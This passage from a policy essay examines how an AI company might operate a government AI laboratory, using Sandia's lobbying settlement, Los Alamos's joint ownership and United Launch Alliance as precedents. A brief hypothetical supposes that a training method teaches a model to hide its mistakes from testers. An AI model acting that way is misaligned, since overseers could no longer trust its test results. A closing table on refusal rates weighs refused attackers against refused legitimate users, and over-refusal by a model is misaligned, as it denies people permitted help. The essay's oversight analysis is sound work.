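The managers then drew up a list of people to contact. A senior Sandia official met a member of New Mexico's congressional delegation, and officials from Sandia and Lockheed Martin met the head of NNSA on September 3, 2009. In 2011 a Lockheed Martin executive wrote to Chu asking for an extension on the same terms. A member of Sandia's strategy team suggested that if Chu refused, they should consider "initiating some heavy Congressional support".

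Sandia's lawyer warned in 2004 that nobody could tolerate "even the suspicion" that the laboratory was helping Lockheed Martin compete at the government's expense. But in May 2010 a Sandia official decided that staff could work on the extension with operating money because no competition had begun. According to an email sent the same day, Sandia had paid for its campaigns for the 1998 and 2003 extensions the same way.

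NNSA's local office raised the alarm in 2013, four years after the presentation, when an inspection of consulting contracts led it to look through Sandia's papers.

### What investigators found and what Sandia admitted

The Inspector General found that Sandia had used contract money to try to influence the extension. He wrote that this "appeared to have violated" the Byrd Amendment, which forbids contractors to spend federal money on lobbying for a federal contract or its renewal, and a FAR provision under which the government does not reimburse the cost of improperly influencing officials. He also concluded that Sandia had broken a contract term against approaching officials or legislators to keep its business.

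Sandia replied that the FAR encourages long relationships with research centers, and that contractors may give an agency the information it needs for a decision before the agency asks for bids. This was a reasonable defense of a paper on Sandia's past performance, but it did not explain why the laboratory needed a plan to reach the Secretary's friends.

The Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015) announced a $4,790,042 settlement on August 21. The department alleged that between 2008 and 2012 Sandia had violated the Byrd Amendment and the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money. Sandia settled without admitting liability, so no court ruled on the allegations. The Center for Public Integrity reported that a spokeswoman said Sandia had believed the costs were allowable, but had "acted too early and too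 independently".

The settlement equaled about two months of Lockheed Martin's maximum fee. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Sandia Corporation Fiscal Year 2015 Performance Evaluation Report* (2015) still called the laboratory's overall performance "outstanding". It lowered the grade for leadership to "Satisfactory" because of the settlement. Leadership counted for only a tenth of that year's performance fee of up to $2.8 million, so the lower grade could have cost the company at most $280,000.

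Lockheed Martin never got its seven years, but it kept the laboratory until April 30, 2017 through a series of short extensions. NNSA granted the last of these while preparing a competition, which Lockheed Martin and other bidders lost to Honeywell's subsidiary. The Energy Department had announced the competition in March 2014, before the Inspector General's report, so the scandal may not have caused it. But the scandal could have hurt Lockheed Martin's bid, because federal rules require officials to consider a bidder's past performance.

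### The argument against a dual role

A university would also want to keep its contract, so the Sandia case is not specific to companies with commercial businesses. Nothing in it suggests that Lockheed Martin took engineers from Sandia to build aircraft. An AI company running the example laboratory would also be tempted to move engineers to its own commercial work, which could weaken mission control, the government's ability to decide what the laboratory does and have that decision carried out.

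The argument is that the company can also use the laboratory's researchers, compute and ideas in its commercial business, and that the sponsor cannot see most of the decisions about how to divide them. Because customers pay the company far more than the government does, the company will favor its commercial business whenever the two conflict.

The company also needs its researchers for its own work, and nobody can properly lead two training runs at once. Compute is less of a problem if the government owns the chips, because the company cannot move them to its own data center. But if the laboratory rents some of its capacity, it may compete with its operator for the same machines. The laboratory and the company can both use a better training method, so they compete only over who learns of it first and whether anyone else learns of it.

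The sponsor could also see some of these decisions more easily than others. The government can record what every chip at its own site is doing, but it cannot sit in on the meeting where the company decides which researchers to offer. Even a public promise can be hard to check from outside. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it then had to a team working on the safety of future AI. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received it and that leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The public learned of this only after the team had broken up.

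The government has already had trouble judging a company's capacity. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to its Mythos model. Officials worried that Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve about 120 organizations without making the model work less well for the government, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A customer has little way to settle such a disagreement, but a government that owned the laboratory could at least check its own machines.

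### Whether the commercial business would win

Recent decisions at AI companies suggest that a company's own business would often steer the laboratory. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), first published by the Financial Times, found that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left after executives rejected his requests for more compute and staff. SpaceX went further and now earns more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, while Elon Musk has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026).

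Some of this evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied that the company was neglecting long-term research and said such research still received most of the compute. People familiar with Tworek's dispute said OpenAI's chief scientist also disagreed with his scientific approach. Google reportedly cut compute for Noam Shazeer's team in favor of another project. Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, soon left for OpenAI (Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*). But the other project may have been just as far from a product as Shazeer's.

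More importantly, these companies were choosing among their own projects and did not have to explain their choices to anyone. An operating contract would give the government a right to complain and some power to punish the company. The argument that the commercial business will always take priority is therefore too strong. The business is likely to take priority when the government cannot see the decision, or when the penalty is smaller than the commercial gain.

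### What a commercial business contributes

Defenders of a dual role can reply that the company is worth hiring because of its commercial business. Its researchers learn from each new model and from the complaints of millions of users, and a group that did only government work for five years would probably fall behind. Chen similarly says of OpenAI that putting research into use speeds up learning. This is the best argument for a dual role, though it only requires that researchers move between the company and the laboratory, not that the same people manage both the laboratory and the company's products.

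Defenders can also argue that a company that cheated the government might lose other customers. AT&T's long management of Sandia suggests that a company with a good reputation will try to protect it. But a company's reputation suffers only if people find out, and at Sandia the penalty came six years after the presentation. An AI company under pressure to release its next model within months may not worry much about a scandal years away.

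Separate accounts would help, and the AI companies can probably produce them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic divided its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 by use. Most of the money went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. However, Sandia Corporation's accounts were integrated with the Energy Department's, according to *Audit Coverage of Cost Allowability for Sandia Corporation* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2019), and this did not prevent the lobbying, because the managers treated lobbying as an ordinary operating cost. Accounts also would not show whether the company had kept a good researcher for itself.

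The company's dual role is a serious risk but not a decisive objection. The department can reduce the risk in the five places where the company's business is most likely to affect the laboratory.

### Which researchers the company sends

The company could meet its staffing targets with people it can easily spare, or send its best researchers and call them back before a product launch. The usual safeguard is to ring-fence the staff, so the company cannot move them or give them other work without the department's consent. The laboratory's director, not the parent company, should also decide the researchers' raises and promotions, or the researchers will keep trying to please their old managers.

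Their skills would become outdated under a complete separation, so the company could replace a quarter of them, or 50 people, every six months on dates fixed in advance.

The department should compare the seniority of the laboratory's researchers with that of colleagues who stayed at the company, and track when people leave the laboratory. If about eight people normally rotate out each month and 40 leave in the month before the parent releases a model, the ring-fence has failed. A less obvious sign of failure would be that the researchers the company credits with its most important models never appear on the laboratory's list.

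### Whose training run goes first

If the laboratory spends $6 billion a year on compute, or about $16 million a day, two weeks of waiting for engineers busy with the parent's model would waste $230 million, more than twice a 1 percent fee. Where the laboratory and the parent rent machines in the same data center, the parent's jobs could also run ahead of the laboratory's.

The contract should give the laboratory a fixed amount of computing time. Government-controlled software should record who used each chip and for what. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes a similar system already in use at Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, which gives its projects time budgets and measures what share of the available time its chips are in use.

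The log also has to withstand deliberate cheating. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify that AI companies have slowed research on more capable AI. The companies would record the chip-hours, user, model and data for each job, publish totals by type of work and let auditors check them. They think this basic method would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. At the laboratory, a 6 percent error would be worth $360 million a year. The government should be able to do better at a site it owns, but even a fairly accurate log could hide a lot of commercial work.

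If the laboratory's jobs wait longer than the parent company's, or are interrupted more often, the parent may be favoring its own work. High chip use alone doesn't show that the laboratory is doing useful work, because staff could fill idle machines with pointless jobs. An auditor should pick some jobs at random each month and ask to see what they produced.

### Which discoveries the government hears about

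If the laboratory's staff found a way to train models for 10 percent less, the parent company would save $200 million on a $2 billion training run. It would gain even more if the government never learned of the method and so could not pass it to anyone else.

Federal patent clauses already require contractors to report inventions, but AI researchers also make many useful discoveries that nobody would patent, such as a better mix of training data or evidence that a popular method fails on large models. The contract should also require a written report, within 30 days, of any result, including a failure, that changes how the laboratory would train its next model.

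Staff might not file the reports. To check, an auditor could choose 50 experiments a quarter from the compute logs, read the results and see whether the important ones led to a report. If several did not, the department should ask whether the parent company has begun using those methods. A sudden fall in reports while spending on experiments stays the same would also be suspicious.

### How the laboratory reports safety problems

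The laboratory would probably use training methods from its parent company's commercial models, so a flaw it discovered might also affect the parent's products. For example, the staff might find that one method teaches a model to hide its mistakes from testers. The parent would then have to delay its next release or sell a product with a known fault. Even without suppressing the finding, the parent's managers could ask for another month of tests or describe the problem as specific to the government's model.

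Research that embarrasses a company can be hard to do inside it. The Irish Times reports that the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI after suggesting that its economic research was turning into promotion. His complaint is limited evidence about safety research, but companies have a similar incentive to avoid embarrassing findings there.

Staff should therefore send safety findings to the department and the parent company at the same time, with the raw test results attached. Independent auditors should repeat some of the tests, including some that found nothing wrong, and compare the date of each test in the logs with the date it was reported. If good news reaches the department in a week and bad news takes two months, someone may be holding back the bad news. Another sign would be a final report that describes a problem as much less serious than the first draft did.

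### Lobbying on AI law

The Byrd Amendment covers lobbying for contracts (Renaud and Kenny, 2015, *Lobbying for Federal Contract Leads to Byrd Amendment $4.8 Million Penalty*). An AI company would also want to influence laws on licensing, liability, safety testing and other matters. Other rules restrict lobbying on legislation with federal money, but the company may lobby with its own money. The danger is that it would use the laboratory's authority to support its lobbying. A warning about freely available models would carry more weight with Congress if it came from a national laboratory than if it came from a company that sells a competing product.

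Sandia came close to this kind of lobbying in documents it prepared each year for New Mexico's congressional delegation. In 2009 an NNSA official objected that 12 of the 15 issues in one document came with a recommendation for new or continued funding. The official thought informing legislators was acceptable but the recommendations amounted to lobbying. Despite the objection, Sandia kept including suggestions in the documents.

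Bidders for a federal contract already have to certify that they have not used federal money to lobby for it. The department should require a broader certificate every three months, signed by the laboratory's director and the parent company's chief executive. It would list every contact with Congress or federal officials about the contract or AI legislation, and who paid for the time. The contract should state that the ban on lobbying with federal money applies even before any competition begins, because Sandia's staff thought it did not. The laboratory could still answer legislators' technical questions, but it would need the department's approval to make any recommendation on a bill.

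A contract term and a lawyer's warning did not stop Sandia from making such approaches, so officials should not rely on the certificate alone. They should check whether the laboratory's briefing papers share phrases with the parent's lobbying material. They should also review consultants' invoices. The inspection that led to the Sandia inquiry found that contractors at four Energy Department sites had paid Wilson's firm about $450,000 without evidence that it had completed the work.

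### Penalties that an AI company would notice

A settlement the size of Sandia's would cost Anthropic less than 40 minutes of revenue. Withholding the yearly fee would not hurt it much either. The department should include both penalties in the contract, but neither would deter a company that could gain several months on its competitors.

Publishing audits and holding executives personally responsible would probably work better. The department could publish the results of each audit without classified details, so that customers and potential recruits would learn of a breach within months. Executives who knowingly signed false certificates could face prosecution, a penalty they could not pass on to shareholders.

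## Choosing between one company and a joint company

Whether the department can collect any penalty from an AI company depends partly on who signs the contract. The operator could be a division of the company, a subsidiary that the company wholly owns, or a limited liability company (LLC) that it owns with other organizations. An LLC's owners normally risk only what they put into it, and they can divide votes and profits almost however they like. Joint ownership also appeals to officials who don't want to favor one company, which is partly why forecasters thought a consortium was the most likely form of government-led project.

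### What the legal form changes

| | Division | Subsidiary with a parent guarantee | LLC with several owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The AI company owes everything | The subsidiary owes it, and the parent must pay if it does not | The LLC owes it, and each owner guarantees the whole amount |
| Accounts | Part of the company's own books | Separate books | Separate books that the other owners can inspect |
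| Governance | The company's usual managers | A board that the parent appoints | A board on which the owners share the votes |
| Government's reach to the parent | Direct | Through the guarantee | Through a guarantee from each owner |

A division is the simplest form, because the AI company itself is the contractor and backs its promises with all its assets. But the laboratory's staff and records would be inside a business that also sells models, and the Department of Energy would have to separate them when the contract ended. The rules for federally funded research centers accept a separate operating unit, but the department's bidding documents may require a separate company. One of its standard provisions, *Requirement for guarantee of performance* (2000), is for contracts where the winner has to set up a "dedicated corporate entity" to do the work.

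A subsidiary has its own books and board, but it usually has no money. AT&T's Sandia Corporation started with $1,000. If the Department of Energy won $200 million in damages from such a company, it would collect almost nothing. The department's *Subpart 970.09—Contractor Qualifications* therefore lets a contracting officer count a parent's resources only if the parent is legally bound to supply them, normally by a performance guarantee.

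The Department of Energy's *Performance Guarantee Agreement*, a form it used for the Nevada nuclear test site, unconditionally commits the parent company to pay the operator's debts and perform its obligations. The government can enforce the guarantee against the parent without suing the operator first. The guarantee survives a merger or bankruptcy, and the operator can agree to contract changes without asking the parent. The parent also states that signing will not breach any of its other contracts. OpenAI or Anthropic could not safely sign that statement before making sure the guarantee would not violate its partners' rights.

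Even so, a guarantee covers only what the operator has promised. If the contract does not require the operator to supply 200 researchers or license its training methods, the parent does not have to either. The parent also still needs to sign the conflict-of-interest clauses itself.

When an LLC has several owners, the department's rule makes them liable "jointly and severally", so the government can demand the full amount from any of them. At Los Alamos, the four owners agreed to divide large losses among themselves 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent. If the government had collected $400 million from the University of California, which had the 50 percent share, the university could have recovered $200 million from the other three.

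### The joint companies at Los Alamos and Livermore

The University of California had run the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories alone since their founding. In 2003 Congress required the Energy Department to open the contracts to competition, and NNSA wanted each bidder to be a company that did nothing but run the laboratory. *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC* (Eklund and Oakley, 2007) describes how the university teamed up with two engineering companies, Bechtel and Washington Group International, and with BWX Technologies, which specialized in nuclear operations. Their joint companies took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007. About 18,000 university employees moved to the new companies, which had almost no other assets.

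The Los Alamos board had 15 seats, but only six governors could vote. The university and Bechtel each appointed three of the six, and one of Bechtel's three had to come from one of the two smaller firms. The university's chair broke ties on most questions. Some decisions had to be unanimous, including those to pay out the fee or spend money that the government would not reimburse.

The owners divided the work by what each was good at. Under Los Alamos National Security's *Limited Liability Company Agreement*, the university led the science and nominated the laboratory's director. Bechtel led operations and business management and nominated the deputy director. The two smaller firms handled nuclear facilities and security. The university or Bechtel could demand that a senior manager be removed for poor management, but not for the manager's scientific views. If the owners could not settle a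 dispute, it went to their chief executives and the chair of the university's regents, and then to binding arbitration.

Replacing the university with joint companies added roughly $100 million a year in costs, although estimates differed widely. The university had earned less than $10 million a year at each laboratory, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). NNSA raised the fee to attract industrial bidders, and it grew to about $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore. Pension contributions and a New Mexico tax that the university had not had to pay also raised costs.

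Some scientists feared that managers would put earning the performance fee ahead of research. The National Research Council repeatedly asked for examples and received none. It did find that typically 10 percent or less of the fee depended on the quality of the science, so managers who put the fee first would have devoted most of their effort to other work.

Safety was a bigger problem at Los Alamos. GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019) reports that the company missed its safety requirements from fiscal 2012 through 2015. One nuclear facility stopped work for more than three years. In February 2014, waste that the laboratory had packaged badly caused an accident at an underground repository. The accident cost hundreds of millions of dollars and contributed to the repository closing for nearly three years. NNSA then paid the company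 $6.25 million of a possible $63 million in award fees, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Nuclear Contractor’s Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*. The company could have continued running the laboratory until 2026, but it lost the contract in 2018.

Joint ownership probably does not explain this failure. The Exchange Monitor noted in 2019 that a nearly identical company was still running Livermore. When the joint company won the Los Alamos contract, the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* reported that the laboratory had also suffered repeated security and safety lapses when the university ran it alone. Adding industrial owners seems to have raised the price without preventing these lapses, as it was meant to do.

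The ownership changed when Triad took over in November 2018. The university, Battelle and Texas A&M are equal partners in Triad, and industrial firms work for them as subcontractors. Kim Budil, then the university's vice president for national laboratories, said this kept the firms from running their own parts of the laboratory at the expense of the whole (Leone, *Returning Los Alamos to Non-Profit Mindset Key to Big Triad Win*, 2018). Budil was not a neutral source, because her university had just won the contract. The maximum fee fell to about $50 million a year, and NNSA expected the reduction to save $76 million over ten years. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022) found that Triad had taken steps to improve safety but still faced challenges. NNSA has since extended its contract to November 2028 (Defense Daily, *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*).

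### A company owned by three rivals

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each own a third of an LLC that runs the example laboratory.

The three AI companies would first have to agree on a director. The university and Bechtel could split the top two jobs because one was a scientific institution and the other managed large projects. Each AI company would want its own person in charge of research. If they took turns choosing the director, the laboratory would have a new one every 20 months. They would do better to hire someone from outside all three companies, with the department's approval, and to prevent any single owner from dismissing that person.

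Each company would then supply about 67 of the 200 researchers. Google could also provide its own chips and data center staff. Otherwise the three would bring much the same knowledge of how to train a frontier model. They would have to choose one company's training software, and the two thirds of researchers from the other companies would have to learn it.

If the owners of a joint company pooled their methods, the laboratory could use the best of each. But researchers who returned to their own companies in the six-monthly rotation would take the other owners' trade secrets with them. Ending the rotation to prevent this would leave the researchers' skills out of date.

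The owners could instead divide the work, so that one company did the initial training, another shaped the model's behavior and the third tested it. Each could then hide its code from the others, but nobody would understand the whole model. The owners could also withhold their best ideas from the joint company, since a company that shares a cheaper training method gives two competitors the same saving.

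The Los Alamos agreement offers only weak protection here. The joint company's owners signed a nondisclosure agreement and promised not to recruit one another's staff during an assignment or for 12 months afterwards. The promise did not cover staff who made the first approach or answered a public advertisement. AI researchers change employers so often that these exceptions would make the promise largely ineffective.

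**Breaking a deadlock.** If three owners had equal votes, they could not tie, but two could repeatedly outvote the third. OpenAI would worry that Google and Anthropic would vote together, because Google is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers. Requiring unanimity would protect OpenAI but let any owner halt the laboratory's work. At Los Alamos, the heads of Bechtel and the University of California regents had 30 days to settle a dispute over a senior appointment before it could go to arbitration. If a dispute left an AI laboratory's chips idle for that long, it would waste nearly $500 million. The department would need the right to impose a temporary decision within days.

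A joint company would help if the government fell out with one of its owners. An owner of the Los Alamos company could not leave without the others' consent, but one that the government debarred from federal contracts was treated as having withdrawn. Under a similar agreement, OpenAI and Google could continue without Anthropic. The Pentagon's supply chain designation is not a debarment, however, so the agreement would have to cover it explicitly.

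### One AI company with other kinds of partner

The Los Alamos arrangement would better suit a team of one AI company, a university, a nonprofit that manages laboratories and an engineering firm. The AI company would lead model training. The university would bring scientists whose careers do not depend on the company, the nonprofit would handle government accounts and classified work, and the engineering firm would build and secure the data centers. Only one owner would have frontier training methods to protect, and the others would gain little commercially from learning them.

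The other owners could also outvote the AI company when its own products were at stake. If it had two of six votes and the nonprofit's chair broke ties, it could not by itself make the laboratory buy its models. This protection is limited because an engineering firm has no way to tell whether the AI company is right when it says that a training run needs another month. Some of the university's seats should therefore go to people who have trained large models.

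The department could go further and copy Triad by making the AI company a subcontractor with no vote. That would reduce the company's influence the most, but also give it less reason to send its best people. The department should then ask the AI company for a separate guarantee, because otherwise it might receive guarantees only from the joint company's owners.

Teams of this kind can also compete with each other. In 2005 the University of California and Bechtel beat a team from Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas, and in 2018 NNSA chose from four proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic could each lead a team, but a company they owned jointly would have almost no competitors.

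### The antitrust position

Antitrust law allows competitors to form joint ventures, within limits. The Clayton Act forbids combinations that may substantially lessen competition, and the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh a genuine venture's benefits against its harm, an approach called the rule of reason. If three companies owned the LLC equally, none would control it, so they would probably not have to file the advance notice required for large mergers. The antitrust agencies could still investigate the venture.

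A joint company would raise two main antitrust concerns. First, a joint bid would combine three of the few companies able to do the work. Second, the owners could use board meetings to learn one another's release dates, chip purchases and prices. A promise not to hire one another's staff would also need care, because such promises are generally illegal unless a legitimate venture reasonably needs them. The Energy Department's invitation to bid together would not make any of this lawful.

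The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which extended a 1984 law, requires courts to judge research ventures under the rule of reason. If the owners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, anyone who later wins an antitrust suit over the disclosed activity recovers only actual damages instead of the usual triple amount. The government can still sue, and the act does not protect exchanges of information on prices, costs or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them.

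The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection against antitrust claims. Officials can sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among companies after finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. An agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The power would suit rival AI companies that needed to share warnings about stolen model weights. Using it for a whole laboratory would be harder to justify, because a single AI company with other partners is a less anticompetitive alternative.

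### United Launch Alliance

The closest precedent for a joint company of rivals comes from rockets. In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only two companies that launched the government's medium and heavy satellites, agreed to combine those businesses in United Launch Alliance. The FTC alleged that this would substantially reduce competition. But the Defense Department argued that a single workforce, launching more often, would make rockets more reliable, and that the benefit to national security outweighed the harm. The FTC deferred to that judgment and did not try to restore the lost competition. It settled in October 2006 on conditions that protected other companies:

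- United Launch Alliance had to work with every maker of government satellites on equivalent terms.
- Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's satellite businesses had to consider other launch companies fairly.
- All three companies had to protect confidential information from competitors.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) required United Launch Alliance to form a separate team for each satellite maker's bid and keep the teams from sharing information. The company could not favor its owners in staffing, resources or design. A compliance officer had ten business days to review each agreement with a satellite maker. Any agreement the officer rejected went to the Secretary of the Air Force, who had another ten to decide. The AI laboratory could use the same timetable for disputes among its owners.

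Even with the conditions, United Launch Alliance had almost no competition for the larger military launches until the Air Force certified SpaceX in 2015. The next year SpaceX won its first contract for these launches at about $83 million, which the Air Force said was roughly 40 percent less than it had been paying. The FTC also looked into whether United Launch Alliance had used an exclusive deal to keep rivals from getting an important Russian-made engine, according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS summarized. United Launch Alliance's rockets were very reliable throughout, which was the benefit the Defense Department had wanted.

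Regulators still use similar conditions. When Boeing bought the aircraft parts maker Spirit, the FTC (2026) approved an order meant to keep Boeing from cutting off rival makers of military aircraft. The order's terms include firewalls, an independent monitor and a Department of War compliance officer, according to the State AG Report.

A joint AI laboratory would harm competition less than United Launch Alliance did, as long as its owners kept their commercial businesses. Boeing and Lockheed Martin stopped competing with each other for government launches, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers. The harm would be greater if the laboratory absorbed the companies' own work. Belfield proposes that an allied partnership begin with a pilot project and later "fold in remaining projects", which would recreate the rocket monopoly in a much larger industry.

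### Whether rivals would keep one another honest

The best argument for a joint company owned by rivals is that each owner would watch the others. If Google tried to put its own work ahead of the laboratory's, OpenAI would have the expertise to notice and a reason to complain. No university or engineering firm could monitor Google as effectively. The department would also depend less on one company's finances, leadership or policy on military use.

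But this works only when the owners' interests differ. All three companies would gain if the laboratory advised agencies to keep buying commercial models, and none would want the government's model to become a serious competitor. Joint ownership would reduce favoritism toward one company but strengthen the owners' shared bias toward commercial models. It would also leave the department with fewer outsiders to ask for a second opinion.

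A joint company would also make responsibility less clear. A guarantee from each owner settles who must pay, but it does not show whose engineers made a mistake in a model that three companies trained together. Financial penalties would also be smaller for each company, which would bear only a third of any fee the department withheld.

For the example laboratory, the department should ask for bids from teams that each include only one frontier AI company, and require every owner to guarantee the contract. It can still pay rivals to check the operator's work by reviewing particular training runs or testing the finished models. They would do this better as outsiders, because they would have no share in the fee and no part in the decisions they were reviewing.

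## Dividing decisions between the government and the operator

The team that wins the contract will have to share decisions with the Energy Department. At the department's laboratories, the government traditionally decides what work it wants and the operator decides how to do it. This division is hard to apply to AI because many decisions about how to build a model also determine what it will do and for whom.

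### The original bargain

The *Executive Report* (2015) that Congress ordered from the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories describes the rule as a bargain that gives both sides some freedom. The operator can use its best methods, and officials can plan programs without managing the details. AT&T had a lot of this freedom at Sandia, where its contract required little more than good industrial practice.

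The arrangement works best when the government can describe what it wants in advance. The Defense Department sets the requirements for a nuclear weapon, and the Energy Department gives its laboratories specific tasks to meet them. Officials can check whether the weapon meets many of those requirements without understanding all the physics.

The arrangement also depends on trust. Officials who leave the methods to the operator have to believe what the laboratory tells them, so the laboratory has to report bad news early.

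### How the department came to manage the details

By 1995 the bargain had largely broken down. A task force led by Robert Galvin, of the electronics company Motorola, concluded that the government was in effect operating the laboratories itself. Its report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), found that some large laboratories had to follow about 30,000 individual requirements. Each laboratory went through 200 to 400 oversight reviews a year, and a single audit team could have 150 people. At least 12 layers of management separated the assistant secretary for defense programs from a bench scientist.

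Many rules began with one person's mistake. For example, after a contractor's employee had a car accident, everyone who drove on laboratory business had to take defensive driving lessons. Senior auditors told the task force that they concentrated on procedures because research produced few finished products they could judge. An AI laboratory would at least produce models that officials could test.

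When the task force asked laboratory staff how much a simpler system would save, they guessed between 10 and 50 percent, or $600 million to $3 billion of the roughly $6 billion the laboratories then cost each year. These were guesses by people who disliked the rules. The task force wanted to turn most of the laboratories into nonprofit corporations with the department as their customer, but the department kept the existing system.

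Nearly 20 years later, a congressional panel on the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants found much the same problem. Its leaders, Norman Augustine and Admiral Richard Mies, testified in March 2014 that too many people could stop essential work, while those responsible for it were often overruled (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel*, 2015). According to the National Academies, the panel's final report in November 2014 said that poor relations between the government and its operators had encouraged "burdensome transactional oversight", or checking individual actions instead of results.

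The 2015 commission blamed both the laboratories and the department. The laboratories had kept some of their contacts with Congress secret, reported problems late and quietly started new programs. The department had responded with more milestones, budget limits and approvals. Almost anyone in the chain of approval could refuse a request, but only the top level could grant it, and each level added its own margin of safety.

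In fiscal 2014 Congress funded nuclear weapons work through one appropriation, which it divided among 70 programs and projects. The money reached the sites in 1,278 separate pots, or 2,369 including money from earlier years. Moving a large sum between the main categories required approval from Congress, which took three to six months. If the example laboratory's chips sat idle for three months awaiting such approval, the government would waste about $1.5 billion.

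The department largely agreed with the commission (Ambrose, 2016, *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*). But the commission had counted more than 50 earlier reviews over four decades, and none had led to comprehensive change.

### The case for closer supervision

Officials had good reasons to supervise the laboratories more closely. The commission acknowledged that Congress had lost trust in some laboratories because of serious failures in safety, security and project management. Officials noticed some problems too late, including Sandia's lobbying campaign and Los Alamos's badly packaged waste.

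Large construction projects have also gone far over budget. GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* (July 2026) notes that GAO has reported inadequate supervision of the department's contractors for more than 30 years. In 2021 officials expected a plutonium plant at Savannah River to cost at most $10.65 billion, but NNSA now thinks it could cost $25 billion. NNSA also found that officials learned late about large cost increases and delays at the Uranium Processing Facility, partly because of poor oversight of the contractor.

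In *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, rejected the commission's emphasis on excessive supervision. It accepted that red tape might be slowing some laboratories but argued that others still needed strong oversight. Augustine, one of the critics of supervision, was not neutral, since he had been chief executive of Lockheed Martin, which ran Sandia. He led the 2014 panel and served on the 2015 commission.

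More supervision does not necessarily make a laboratory safer, though. Galvin's task force cited a study of 13 laboratories where spending on environment, safety and health doubled between 1985 and 1990. Lost work days, radiation exposure and similar measures stayed the same or got worse, although better reporting may explain some of the worse figures.

The department's Office of Science, which oversees ten laboratories, had more success with frequent reviews by independent experts. GAO found that these reviews helped the office catch problems before they affected costs or schedules, and in 2009 it took the office off its list of high-risk programs. NNSA has stayed on the list, although its laboratories face more burdensome and duplicative assessments than the department's other laboratories. The comparison is imperfect because NNSA's work is more dangerous, but it suggests that expert reviews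 of whether a project will work are more useful than checks on paperwork.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Department of Energy is now giving some decisions back to the laboratories. In March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered changes meant to reduce "unnecessary administrative burden", according to the department's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution*. One change let officials delegate approval of construction projects costing up to $300 million, up from $50 million. By January 2026 the Office of Science had let laboratory directors approve the main stages of 20 projects at nine laboratories.

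Laboratory directors praised the order, while senior Democrats on the committees that fund the Department of Energy feared overruns and delays (Zhang, *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories*, 2025). The department also updated its operating rules in August 2026 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*, 2026). It revised or canceled about 58 directives in the first phase of this update, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026).

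It is too early to tell whether the reforms work, and the department may never find out. GAO found that the department had set no specific goals or measures for the new approval rules, and the Office of Science had not estimated the savings.

NNSA refused to let laboratory directors approve any projects. Its lawyers advised that approving projects is an inherently governmental function, which only federal employees may perform. Two parts of the same department therefore disagree about what an operator may decide. The example laboratory's training runs are not construction projects, but a $2 billion run would cost more than six times the new limit. The department should get a legal opinion before it lets the operator approve such a run.

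### Whether "what" and "how" can be separated in AI

A training run can give a model abilities that its developers did not expect, so the government might not know what it has ordered until the operator has built it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a safety plan for a project under direct government control, makes this point. It would have a board of experts judge technical safety and leave strategy to other officials. But it concedes in a footnote that there is "not a bright line" between the two, since fear of falling behind a rival could affect how much risk the experts accept.

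**Training data.** If the department orders a model for biology research, the staff have to decide whether to train it on papers about how viruses become more contagious. The papers would help people who design vaccines, but they would also help someone trying to start an epidemic. The staff also have to decide whether to use classified documents. Users may be able to get a model to repeat what it learned, so training it on classified documents in effect limits its use to people with security clearances.

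**Refusal behavior.** Developers train models to refuse some requests, but no model can perfectly tell a harmful request from a legitimate one. Suppose 10,000 people a day ask the laboratory's model to write code that exploits a software flaw. Of these, 9,900 are testing their own networks and 100 are planning attacks.

| Setting | Attackers refused | Legitimate users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 |
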